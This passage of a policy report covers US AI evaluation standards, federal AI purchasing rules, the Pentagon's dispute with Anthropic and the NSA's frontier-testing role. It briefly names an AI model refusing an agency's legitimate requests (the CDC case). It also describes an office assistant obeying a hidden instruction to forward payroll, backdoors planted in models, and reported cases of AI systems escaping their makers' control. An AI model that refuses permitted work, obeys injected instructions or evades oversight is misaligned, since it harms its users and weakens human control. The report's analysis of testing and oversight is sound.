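The document mostly covers tests of ability. It leaves out attempts to defeat safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps people do something harmful (uplift), and how to interpret results. It refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. Many of the questions that matter most for safety are therefore outside its scope. The Center has started work on one of them, uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced draft guidance on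 24 November, with comments open until 22 February 2027.

### Agents and private test data

Work on standards for agents is at an earlier stage. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which the Center launched in February, has three parts: voluntary guidelines to inform industry's standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and identity. The NSF supports the protocols through its funding for open-source software. NIST began by requesting comments on agent security, due by 9 March, and on a paper about identity and authorisation, due by 2 April. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised institutions to take part early, before the resulting standards influence purchasing requirements and supervisors.

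Identity may be the part most ready for a standard. When the office assistant follows a hidden instruction to forward the payroll, other software may receive only the employee's login and treat the request as the employee's. If the assistant had its own identity, with permission to read email but not to open payroll files, the attack would fail even if the model followed the instruction. Computer security already has standards for logins and permissions, so committees would not need to fix the model's weakness first.

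The Center is also taking part in research on how to test a model when neither the model nor the test data can be shared, a problem that a testing standard would eventually have to address. For example, a hospital may want to test a model on patient records that it cannot send to the developer, while the developer refuses to hand over the model. In March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for such cases. OpenMined's PySyft lets a researcher send test code to the data's owner, who checks the code, runs it and returns only the result.

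NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards and best practices, but it is still at the first step of that process. Keeping test questions private makes a result harder for outsiders to check. A standard could require evaluators to disclose how many private questions they used, how they chose them and who checked the answers, without revealing the questions.

### How far the margin-of-error rule has got

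In November 2024, Evan Miller of Anthropic published a guide to calculating margins of error for language model tests. The Center's January 2026 draft covered the reporting of results, and NIST published its statistical report in February. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommended reporting results with a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval. The same month, Amironesei and Dunietz included confidence intervals in the documentation draft but only as an optional entry.

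The rule is therefore in a draft that NIST has not yet submitted to a standards body. If SC 42 accepted the draft in early 2027 and took three years to publish it, which is not unusual, the standard would appear in early 2030, more than five years after Miller's guide. OpenAI released o1 a month after that guide, and by April 2026 the Center was testing GPT-5.5. If developers replace their leading models every four months, they will have gone through about 15 generations by 2030.

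| Work | Subject | Began | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Managing AI risks | July 2021 | Published January 2023 |
| Zero draft on documentation | Describing models and datasets | March 2025 | First full draft, July 2026 |
| Zero draft on testing | Planning tests | March 2025 | Outline, as of July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Testing AI that generates text | June 2025 | Working draft, mid-2026 |
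| AI 800-2 | Running automated benchmarks | January 2026 | Draft; comments closed in March 2026 |
| International Network's practices | Automated tests by outsiders | December 2025 | Published July 2026 |
| Agent standards initiative | Agent security, identity and protocols | February 2026 | Collecting comments, spring 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | November 2026 | Draft; comments open to February 2027 |

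The dates in the second column from the right mark the first public step or meeting, so they don't account for earlier research. The Network finished in about seven months, partly because only ten members had to agree and it was not writing a formal standard.

SC 42's own project on generative AI, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, better shows the pace of the formal process. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) entry, *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, lists the vote on the proposed project as closing on 10 June 2025. The German institute (DIN) entry, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, dates the project's start to 12 September. According to ISO, a working group has since prepared a draft on assessing the quality and safety of systems that answer text prompts, including by red teaming.

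Even agreeing on terms can take years. SC 42 published its main standard on AI terms in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out. iTeh's *EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023/oprA1:2025* (2025) lists March 2027 as the European publication date for an amendment on generative AI. NIST published its first draft of terms for attacks on AI in October 2019 and the first finished edition of AI 100-2 in January 2024, more than four years later, although AI 100-2 is guidance and needed no international vote.

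Slow standard-setting matters less for rules that stay valid as models change. A margin of error will mean the same thing in 2030, but a standard that named particular questions or attacks would probably be useless by then.

### Too early or too late?

Some researchers think the science is too immature to standardise, and good evidence supports them. NIST acknowledged in January 2026 that consistent practices for AI evaluation were "only beginning to emerge". The Network warns that automatic scoring can lead evaluators to test what a machine can mark instead of what they wanted to know. A standard would make this problem worse if it gave developers a reason to improve only the score.

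An AI agent's average success rate can be a misleading measure of its reliability. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which Princeton University researchers submitted to the Center, describes their work on agent reliability. An agent with an average success rate of 80 per cent might complete the same eight tasks out of ten every time. Another agent with the same average might have an 80 per cent chance of completing any given task, so it would complete that task five times in a row only about a third of the time. A standard that required developers to report only the average would not show customers which kind of agent they were buying.

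The opposite worry is that others will write the rules if NIST waits. The industry consortium MLCommons reports that an SC 42 standard on verification and validation cites MLCommons benchmarks as examples, and the consortium is also contributing to ISO/IEC TS 42119-8. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the Director of National Intelligence may let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards. Companies know a lot about testing, but an organisation they controlled might well lack the balance that OMB requires of a consensus body. Circular A-119 would still allow agencies to use that organisation's rules if no suitable consensus standard existed.

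Singapore proposed ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, according to IDM, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already contains requirements for the validity and reproducibility of evaluations. The United States can send experts to SC 42 and vote on the Singaporean proposal, but it has no vote on European rules that American companies may have to follow. Joining Singapore's project seems more useful than starting a rival one.

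Groups that often disagree about regulation support NIST's efforts. Richards (2025) praised the zero-draft process on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups commended the Center for trying to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, and asked it to strengthen and expand the work.

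It is probably sensible to standardise terms, records and reporting now, and leave particular tests and pass marks until researchers know more. SC 42 has partly done this by making ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects still under development and reviews sooner than a full standard.

But some rules are weak even where the methods are mature. Statisticians calculated margins of error long before language models existed, yet a company could omit them and still conform to NIST's documentation draft. SC 42 could require them for any published score by changing one entry in the template. A large customer could require them much sooner by writing its own profile and buying only from suppliers that follow it.

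## From evaluations to federal purchasing rules, 2024–2026

A federal agency can make a voluntary document binding on a supplier by requiring compliance with it in a contract. The US government is one of the few customers large enough to impose such a rule by itself. A company can still refuse the contract. If it signs and ignores the clause, the agency can withhold payment or end the contract, and a company that knowingly makes a false claim of compliance may owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

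### How SP 800-171 became compulsory

The best-developed example comes from computer security. In June 2015 NIST published Special Publication 800-171, for contractors that keep sensitive but unclassified government information, such as engineering drawings, on their own computers. The edition now used in defence contracts has 110 requirements, including that staff use more than a password to log in over a network.

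The Defense Department made the document binding on contractors that August through a contract clause, and later gave them until the end of 2017 to comply. It rarely checked whether they had. A company attested that it met the requirements by signing the contract, so companies that had spent money on security were bidding against rivals that might not have.

In early 2018, Chinese government hackers stole 614 gigabytes of data from a Navy contractor, including plans for a submarine-launched missile. In July 2019, the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the contractors it examined did not consistently use basic protections such as strong passwords. The department concluded that it could not rely on contractors' own assurances about their security.

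From November 2020, contractors had to report a score. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, so the score can fall as low as −203. Most companies still calculated their own scores. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant it had hired put the score at −142 in July 2022, but the company did not correct its report until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case.

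The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it published in January 2020 and simplified in 2021. Under CMMC, most companies that hold the more sensitive information need a certificate from an accredited private assessor every three years, an arrangement similar to NIST's validation of cryptographic modules. The requirement began to enter contracts on 10 November 2025, at first mainly as self-assessment. The department planned to make outside certificates routine starting a year later, more than 11 years after NIST published the guidance.

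Writing the guidance into contracts also kept an older edition in use. NIST issued a new edition of SP 800-171 in May 2024, but the department had just told contractors to stay with the 2020 edition so that they would not have to change course while preparing for certification. Using an older edition does little harm for advice on passwords, but it would matter more for tests of AI agents, which go out of date much faster.

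### The White House purchasing memoranda

OMB sets the rules on AI for civilian agencies through memoranda to agency heads. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, calls them "intermediate instruments" for turning general principles into procedures. The memoranda apply to vendors only through agency contracts, and they mostly exclude national security systems.

| Date | Memorandum | What agencies had to do | What vendors had to test or disclose |
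|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | M-24-10, on using AI | Test and monitor AI that affects people's rights or safety | Nothing directly, though agencies needed vendors' documents for their own tests |
| September 2024 | M-24-18, on buying AI | Write testing and monitoring into contracts | How they had trained and evaluated a system, including red-team results for generative AI |
| April 2025 | M-25-21, replacing M-24-10 | Test and monitor "high-impact" AI | Nothing directly |
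| April 2025 | M-25-22, replacing M-24-18 | Protect government data, avoid dependence on one vendor, prefer American AI | Enough for the agency to test and monitor the system |
| December 2025 | M-26-04, on "unbiased" AI | Buy only language models that follow two principles | A usage policy, a description of the model and guidance for users; sometimes results of bias tests |

The 2025 replacements followed an order that President Trump signed three days after taking office. According to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the order directed OMB to align the 2024 purchasing memorandum with a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. The two new memoranda, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence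 in Government* (2025), emphasized speed more but kept many of the safeguards. According to the National Law Review, agencies must still train the people who oversee high-impact AI, offer appeals to those it affects and stop using systems that fall short. They must also publish any waivers and the reasons for them.

None of the five memoranda makes a purchase depend on an evaluation by NIST or the Center. In 2024 OMB encouraged agencies to use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which sets no passing score. Agencies that cannot inspect the internal workings of a vendor's model may send the model questions and study its answers, or give the vendor test data and accept the vendor's results. The second method is much weaker because the vendor tests its own product.

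OMB's December memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), has the same weakness. Its two principles are "truth-seeking", which covers accuracy and honesty about uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality". Hickok (2026) objects that OMB lets vendors evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts too little scrutiny. Neutrality is especially hard to check through self-evaluation because it has no agreed benchmark, so two vendors could each write 200 political questions, measure different things and both declare their models neutral.

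Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* reports that agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies. It also reports exemptions for free open-source licences and for models that contractors use only for their own administration. The memorandum lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB acts to keep it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence*.

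### The Center's agreement with the General Services Administration

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the rest of the government. It runs USAi, a platform on which agencies can try AI models from several companies before committing to one. Bordoloi (2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using USAi in June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year.

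NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced on 18 March that the Center would help test models for the platform. Before agencies deploy a model, the Center is to give GSA software and advice on choosing benchmarks, interpreting the scores and trying the model in real federal work. The two also plan checklists that GSA says other agencies can use for their own purposes. After deployment, agencies are to get tools for measuring how the model performs on their specific tasks.

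The second stage matters because developers replace models and staff find new uses for them, but it requires a lot of checking. Suppose an agency checks 200 of a model's answers each month and normally finds that 5 per cent are wrong. An update then raises the true error rate to 8 per cent. If the agency sets its alarm at 17 errors, a threshold that would produce a false alarm about one month in 40, it has only about a 43 per cent chance of noticing the change in the first month. Agencies that use the same model for similar work could detect the change sooner by pooling their samples, which is a good argument for a shared platform.

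The agreement should make agencies better at choosing models, but it does not require them to choose a safe one. NIST and GSA announced no minimum score, and the Center cannot keep a model off USAi.

### GSA's proposed AI clause

A contract clause could supply the missing requirement. On 6 March 2026 GSA published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which its contracting officers would have to insert in contracts for AI. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) notes that the clause would have overridden a seller's terms on AI, including terms the government had accepted. BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* adds that contractors would have had to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours and let the government use their systems for any lawful purpose, and that GSA could have run its own benchmarks on those systems, including tests of ideological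 neutrality.

That right to test was the draft's most useful feature for AI safety, since GSA would not have had to rely on the vendor's word. But the draft tied it to very broad rights over the product, and companies had little time to respond. GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and postponed the clause to a later update of its main purchasing catalogue, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

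On 17 June GSA proposed a revised clause. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes it as covering large language models that process government data, a narrower subject than the AI systems of the March draft. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that GSA also pulled back from the "any lawful Government purpose" licence. The revised clause would let contractors keep trade secrets out of their documentation and give them written notice and time to fix a breach before GSA ended a contract. It was still open to comment. Its title refers to safeguarding data, which suggests that the clause had moved far from testing how models behave.

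### What FedRAMP tests

Agencies already require one kind of test. FedRAMP, which GSA also runs, clears cloud services for federal use. Assessors check how a provider controls access, encrypts data, installs security updates and responds to break-ins. The criteria come from a NIST catalogue of security controls, so purchasing rules have again made NIST guidance compulsory. The strictest level for unclassified data has about 400 controls.

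For the office assistant in the earlier example, FedRAMP would give some assurance that intruders could not read the payroll file on the provider's servers. It would not show whether the assistant would obey a hidden instruction to forward the file, because the assistant would be using access it was supposed to have. FedRAMP also does not test whether a model's answers are true or whether it would help someone make a weapon. GSA says a newer route, FedRAMP 20x, speeds up the approval of generative AI platforms, but faster approval does not fill these gaps. An official who sees "FedRAMP High" in a brochure could easily assume that somebody has tested the model itself.

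### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude received FedRAMP High authorisation in June 2025. In March 2026 the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. The department had cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

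In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It said its testing showed that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The department did not want a supplier to have a veto over lawful operations. Defense Secretary Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them.

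Anthropic refused the department's final demand on 26 February 2026. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. The department formalised the designation on 3 March under two laws, which led to two court cases.

One law, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the law applies to covert acts, not to an open disagreement over contract terms. She also ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, but accepted that the department could buy from another supplier.

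The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition that includes manipulating a product to deny its function. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under that law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority did not require a bad motive, and found that Anthropic had lost the work for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at intentional subversion through deception.

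The designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

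### A designation without a test

No failed evaluation led to the designation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, also wrote the risk assessment. In the four-page memorandum, he warned that Claude might drift, contain hidden biases or backdoors, or stop working in the middle of an operation. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access or change a model once the department has installed it, so the government later focused on the risk of a new version arriving already sabotaged. The appeals court took this risk seriously because the department cannot keep using an old model forever.

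The department and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it, but the official record of the decision contains no discussion of this testing and no explanation of why it would miss the danger. At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that AI models are too enormous and opaque for the department to evaluate as it would hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*). Evidence from IARPA's TrojAI programme supports this argument to some extent. Even good detectors missed some planted backdoors, and a developer that wanted to hide one would have far more ways to do it than NIST's staff tried.

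But the same argument applies to every supplier, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A common standard for accepting new versions would have helped by requiring the department to put all its suppliers through the same tests or state what evidence set Anthropic apart.

A standard could have settled only part of the dispute. Military testers could check whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets, and a good enough result would have weakened Anthropic's objection. But testing can't establish how much a government should surveil its citizens, or who should decide.

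The effects spread beyond the armed forces. According to the California court's order, GSA immediately suspended Anthropic's models on USAi. Less than three weeks later, GSA announced its testing agreement with the Center. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had built the nuclear classifier with Anthropic, told its teams to pause work that used the company's AI. Lin blocked the government-wide ban in late March, and MeriTalk reported in April that civilian agencies could use Claude again but defence contractors could not use it in Pentagon work.

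CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the appeals court turned a defence against foreign spies into a way to pressure suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case, but its concern also applies to safety research. A company that tells a military customer its model is not ready for some task may now wonder whether it is risking its other federal business. The majority's reasoning is somewhat reassuring, because a supplier could report the weakness and still accept the contract term. Congress may also intervene. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of the July hearing, mentions a defence bill that would stop the department from designating American companies for declining contract terms.

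### How much leverage the government has

The government is a less important customer for AI developers than for weapons makers. Anthropic's $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or roughly 0.7 per cent of the approximately $14 billion in annual revenue the company reported in February 2026. In 2025 GSA also negotiated introductory deals in which OpenAI and Anthropic charged agencies a dollar. Losing a one-dollar deal would cost a developer almost no revenue, and developers are unlikely to redesign their main models for so small a share of their sales.

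The government's power over companies that sell to it extends beyond the money it pays them. Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, far more than the department was paying it. A purchasing rule that contractors had to pass on to their own suppliers, as they must with the clause on SP 800-171, could likewise affect AI companies that sell nothing to the government directly, which is a strong reason to be careful about what such a rule says.

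Vendors will also aim for the minimum. Suppose a clause allows an assistant to obey at most 5 of 100 hidden instructions, and the assistant's true rate is 7 per cent. It should fail, but it has about a 29 per cent chance of passing by luck. A vendor that runs four such tests on fresh instructions and reports only the best result has about a 75 per cent chance of showing a pass. The clause could require vendors to report every run, but the MORSECORP case suggests somebody would have to check that they did. It would be safer for the Center or an accredited laboratory to hold and run the test.

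Outside checks are hardest on small companies. The Defense Department estimates that a CMMC assessment costs a small firm about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000, not counting the cost of meeting the requirements. Spread over the three years, that is 7 per cent of annual defence revenue for a small firm with $500,000 of defence work a year, and less than 0.1 per cent for a larger firm with $50 million. Many small AI vendors build products on a large developer's model, so agencies could reduce these vendors' costs by testing that model once and asking each vendor to test only what it has added.

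Military and civilian buyers also want different things from the same model. A tax office may want strict safeguards on a chatbot that answers the public, while a military cyber unit may need a model that will write attack code. Civilian agencies need exceptions too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to adjust the agency's access. A single government-wide pass mark would therefore be wrong for some agencies, but they could share the tests and set their own thresholds.

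GSA could start with requirements that suit nearly every buyer. Its clause could require vendors to report all their test results with margins of error, say which version they tested and allow the government to repeat the tests. The Center's draft guidance on running benchmarks, AI 800-2, already covers much of what the clause would need to cite. To avoid the trouble with SP 800-171, the clause should cite the current edition and give vendors a few months to adopt each new one.

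## The NSA and the White House take the lead in frontier testing, June to December 2026

Purchasing rules apply only to models that agencies want to buy. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which covers new models before their release, regardless of who will buy them. The order gives the main testing role to the NSA. It does not mention the Center, although five leading developers had agreed by May to let the Center test their models.

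### What the order requires

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) until 1 August to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for developers.

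Suppose a company has almost finished a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Under the framework, the company can ask the government whether the model is above the threshold. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as banks or electricity companies, which could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. The company and the government choose these partners together. The public may have to wait much longer than 30 days, because the partners get the model first.

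An earlier version of the order set the period at 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Trump rejected that version in May, hours before the planned signing. White House adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let AI companies comply without delaying their releases. That seems plausible if the government can test a model while its developer is still doing final checks, but a month is not long to examine a model that can do many kinds of hacking.

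The NSA can label a model even if the company refuses to hand it over. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that the NSA decides which models to label through a classified benchmark that companies can neither see nor contest. The NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model without the developer's help, so an unwelcome label would probably come after release.

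The order requires the three lead agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, on the benchmark, the threshold and the framework. NIST has no guaranteed say in the resulting determinations, because it is not among the officials whom the NSA's director must consult before making one. Those officials include the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House.

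The order does not make entirely clear what the NSA's director determines. It directs the agencies to "determine the threshold" and then gives "such a determination" to the director, which literally means that the director sets the threshold. The think tank IAPS instead interprets the order to mean that several agencies set the threshold and the director decides which models meet it. This interpretation fits the section as a whole better, because the section gives the benchmark to three agencies jointly. Under either interpretation, the NSA helps set the threshold and then applies it.

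Section 3 of the order ends by stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. This stops officials from using section 3 as their authority but doesn't limit the government's other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to suspend exports of two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and to keep foreign nationals from using them. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) attributes this to Reuters, which had seen Lutnick's letter. Anthropic disabled both models. On PBS, the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar called it the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company that its models were unsafe for the public and had to be shut off. Other developers will have known about this when deciding whether to join a voluntary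 programme.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the framework could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It adds that collecting sensitive model details in government systems would create a target for spies. The order provides no new money.

### NSPM-11 and the AI Security Center

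On 5 June the White House issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, that replaced Biden's 2024 plan for testing. It expands the work of the NSA's AI Security Center, set up in 2023 to help protect AI systems that matter to national security. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director had until 3 October to form partnerships with willing companies through the center. The partners may share intelligence about threats, attack models together to find weaknesses, vet staff and improve the security of data centres. One aim is to prevent distillation, in which rivals copy American models by training their own on the American models' outputs.

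The AI Security Center's main job under the memorandum is to protect models from theft and attack, while the benchmark in the June order measures what a model could do to other people's computers. A company may now discuss both with the NSA and also test its models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Making that center industry's main point of contact was meant to prevent this kind of duplication.

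The NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence also had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Kratsios and Cairncross review these methods before publication, "where appropriate", so some may stay secret. The memorandum directs agencies to prioritize research on making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, if Congress provides the money. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, which is close to what DARPA wants from AI Forge. It also calls for a plan that includes a test range for national security AI and orders an update of the directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

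Companies have some reason to be wary of these partnerships. The memorandum requires that no company be able to disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, and it directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A developer that reports a weakness to the AI Security Center is informing part of a department that may also be its customer and that had already excluded Anthropic over contract terms.

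A week later Trump signed another memorandum, which widened the NSA's authority over the security of national security systems, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026). The NSA director's title in this role, "National Manager", dates from President Reagan's 1984 directive, which Congress partly undid with the Computer Security Act. The 2026 documents make the NSA the main judge of commercial products that civilians use, but they do not restore its old power to approve civilian standards.

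### Halted reports, departing directors and a secret framework

Published texts establish what Trump ordered in June. Much of what people believe about the Center's decline rests on unnamed officials.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Collin Burns leaves after four days as the Center's director | Anonymous sources for the reasons |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Published text |
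| 5 June | NSPM-11 | Published text; classified annex to follow |
| 9 June | Press reports a halt to the Center's public reports | Anonymous sources |
| 20 July | Chris Fall, the next director, resigns | Commerce Department statement |
| August | White House finishes the testing framework | News reports; text unpublished |
| 29 September | Order on the term "super intelligence" | Published text |
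| September | Voluntary safety accord with AI companies | White House request; monitoring unexplained |
| 12 October | Press reports a plan to move three Center officials to the White House | Anonymous White House official |
| Autumn | White House office refuses to release framework documents | Letter to the group that had requested them |
| 8 November | Press reports that Center officials now report informally to the White House | Two anonymous former officials |

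Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Slashdot (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that the White House forced Burns out, partly because of the job at Anthropic and partly because some senior figures had not heard of the appointment in advance. Fall, a scientist who had worked at the Energy Department during Trump's first term, took over and resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Quartz (2026) reported that the department gave no reason and promised a new director within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, a department spokesperson told CyberScoop. The Center still had no permanent head in November.

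The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the halt to public reports. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's article, Cairncross was among the officials who told the Center to stop while the government implemented the June order. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the Center was already doing. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the halt, saying only that many agencies contribute to Trump's AI agenda.

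Later events support the Journal's account. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, stated in November that the Center had stopped publishing its research. That is slightly too broad, since the Center published draft guidance on measuring uplift later that month. The halt seems to cover test results for named models. It has continued even though the White House finished the framework in August, which removed at least part of the reason given for the halt.

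CBS News (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the framework. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested unreleased American models alongside the Center. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

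The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the framework documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Officials have good reason to keep the benchmark's questions secret, but it is less clear why they need to withhold the rules that companies are supposed to follow.

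Trump met AI company leaders at the end of September, after several reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. He asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" as part of a voluntary safety accord, but by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor them. A few days after the meeting, he announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)) to coordinate federal AI policy and dealings with industry (Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026)). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, became the administration's "AI czar". In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

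It has become unclear whom the Center reports to. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the Center about six months before October, which would be around the time Burns left. It also reported that three senior Center officials would now move to the White House and report to the two men. An unnamed White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press said the Center reported informally to a White House office. These accounts broadly agree, but no public document changes the formal arrangement, under which the Center reports to NIST's director.

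### The Center's budget and staff

The Associated Press puts the Center's annual budget at $10 million, while some reports put it at $55 million. Both figures come from the statement that accompanied the fiscal 2026 spending law. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* records that Trump signed the law on 23 January 2026.

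Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* reports that Congress directed "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" to expanding NIST's AI work through the Center. A letter from House members, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), treats the $10 million as part of the $55 million. Even the full $10 million is about half of 1 per cent of NIST's $1.85 billion.

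Britain's institute has roughly eight times as much funding, according to the Associated Press, which calls the Center "tiny" and mentions departures but gives no staff count. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The Center can borrow experts and equipment from other agencies, but losing three senior officials would still be serious for a unit of that size.

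The Center's workload is also growing. If five developers each release a major model every four months, the Center has 15 to test a year and can spend at most about $670,000 on each, even if it does nothing else. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that requiring testing before release would be effective only if the Center had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

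### The case for the NSA

The NSA knows about unpublished flaws in widely used software and about how foreign governments break into networks, so it can write better tests. The Center's 2024 test of o1 used public hacking challenges, whose solutions may well have been in o1's training data. The NSA could instead give a model software with a flaw known only to the agency and a few others, and see whether the model finds it. It could also judge whether the model's methods would help a hostile government that already has skilled hackers, which a tester without access to intelligence can only guess at.

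Publishing such a test would be reckless. According to Breaking Defense, the latest models can find thousands of previously unknown flaws in common software. Criminals could exploit a list of these flaws before they are fixed, so the people who handle it need security clearances and protected computers. The NSA has both, but the Center has few cleared staff or protected computers.

Putting testing close to the people who will act on the results also has some merit. If testers found that a model could shut down hospitals, officials would need to warn the hospitals, talk to the developer and perhaps delay the release, all within days. The NSA and CISA already deal with emergencies of this kind.

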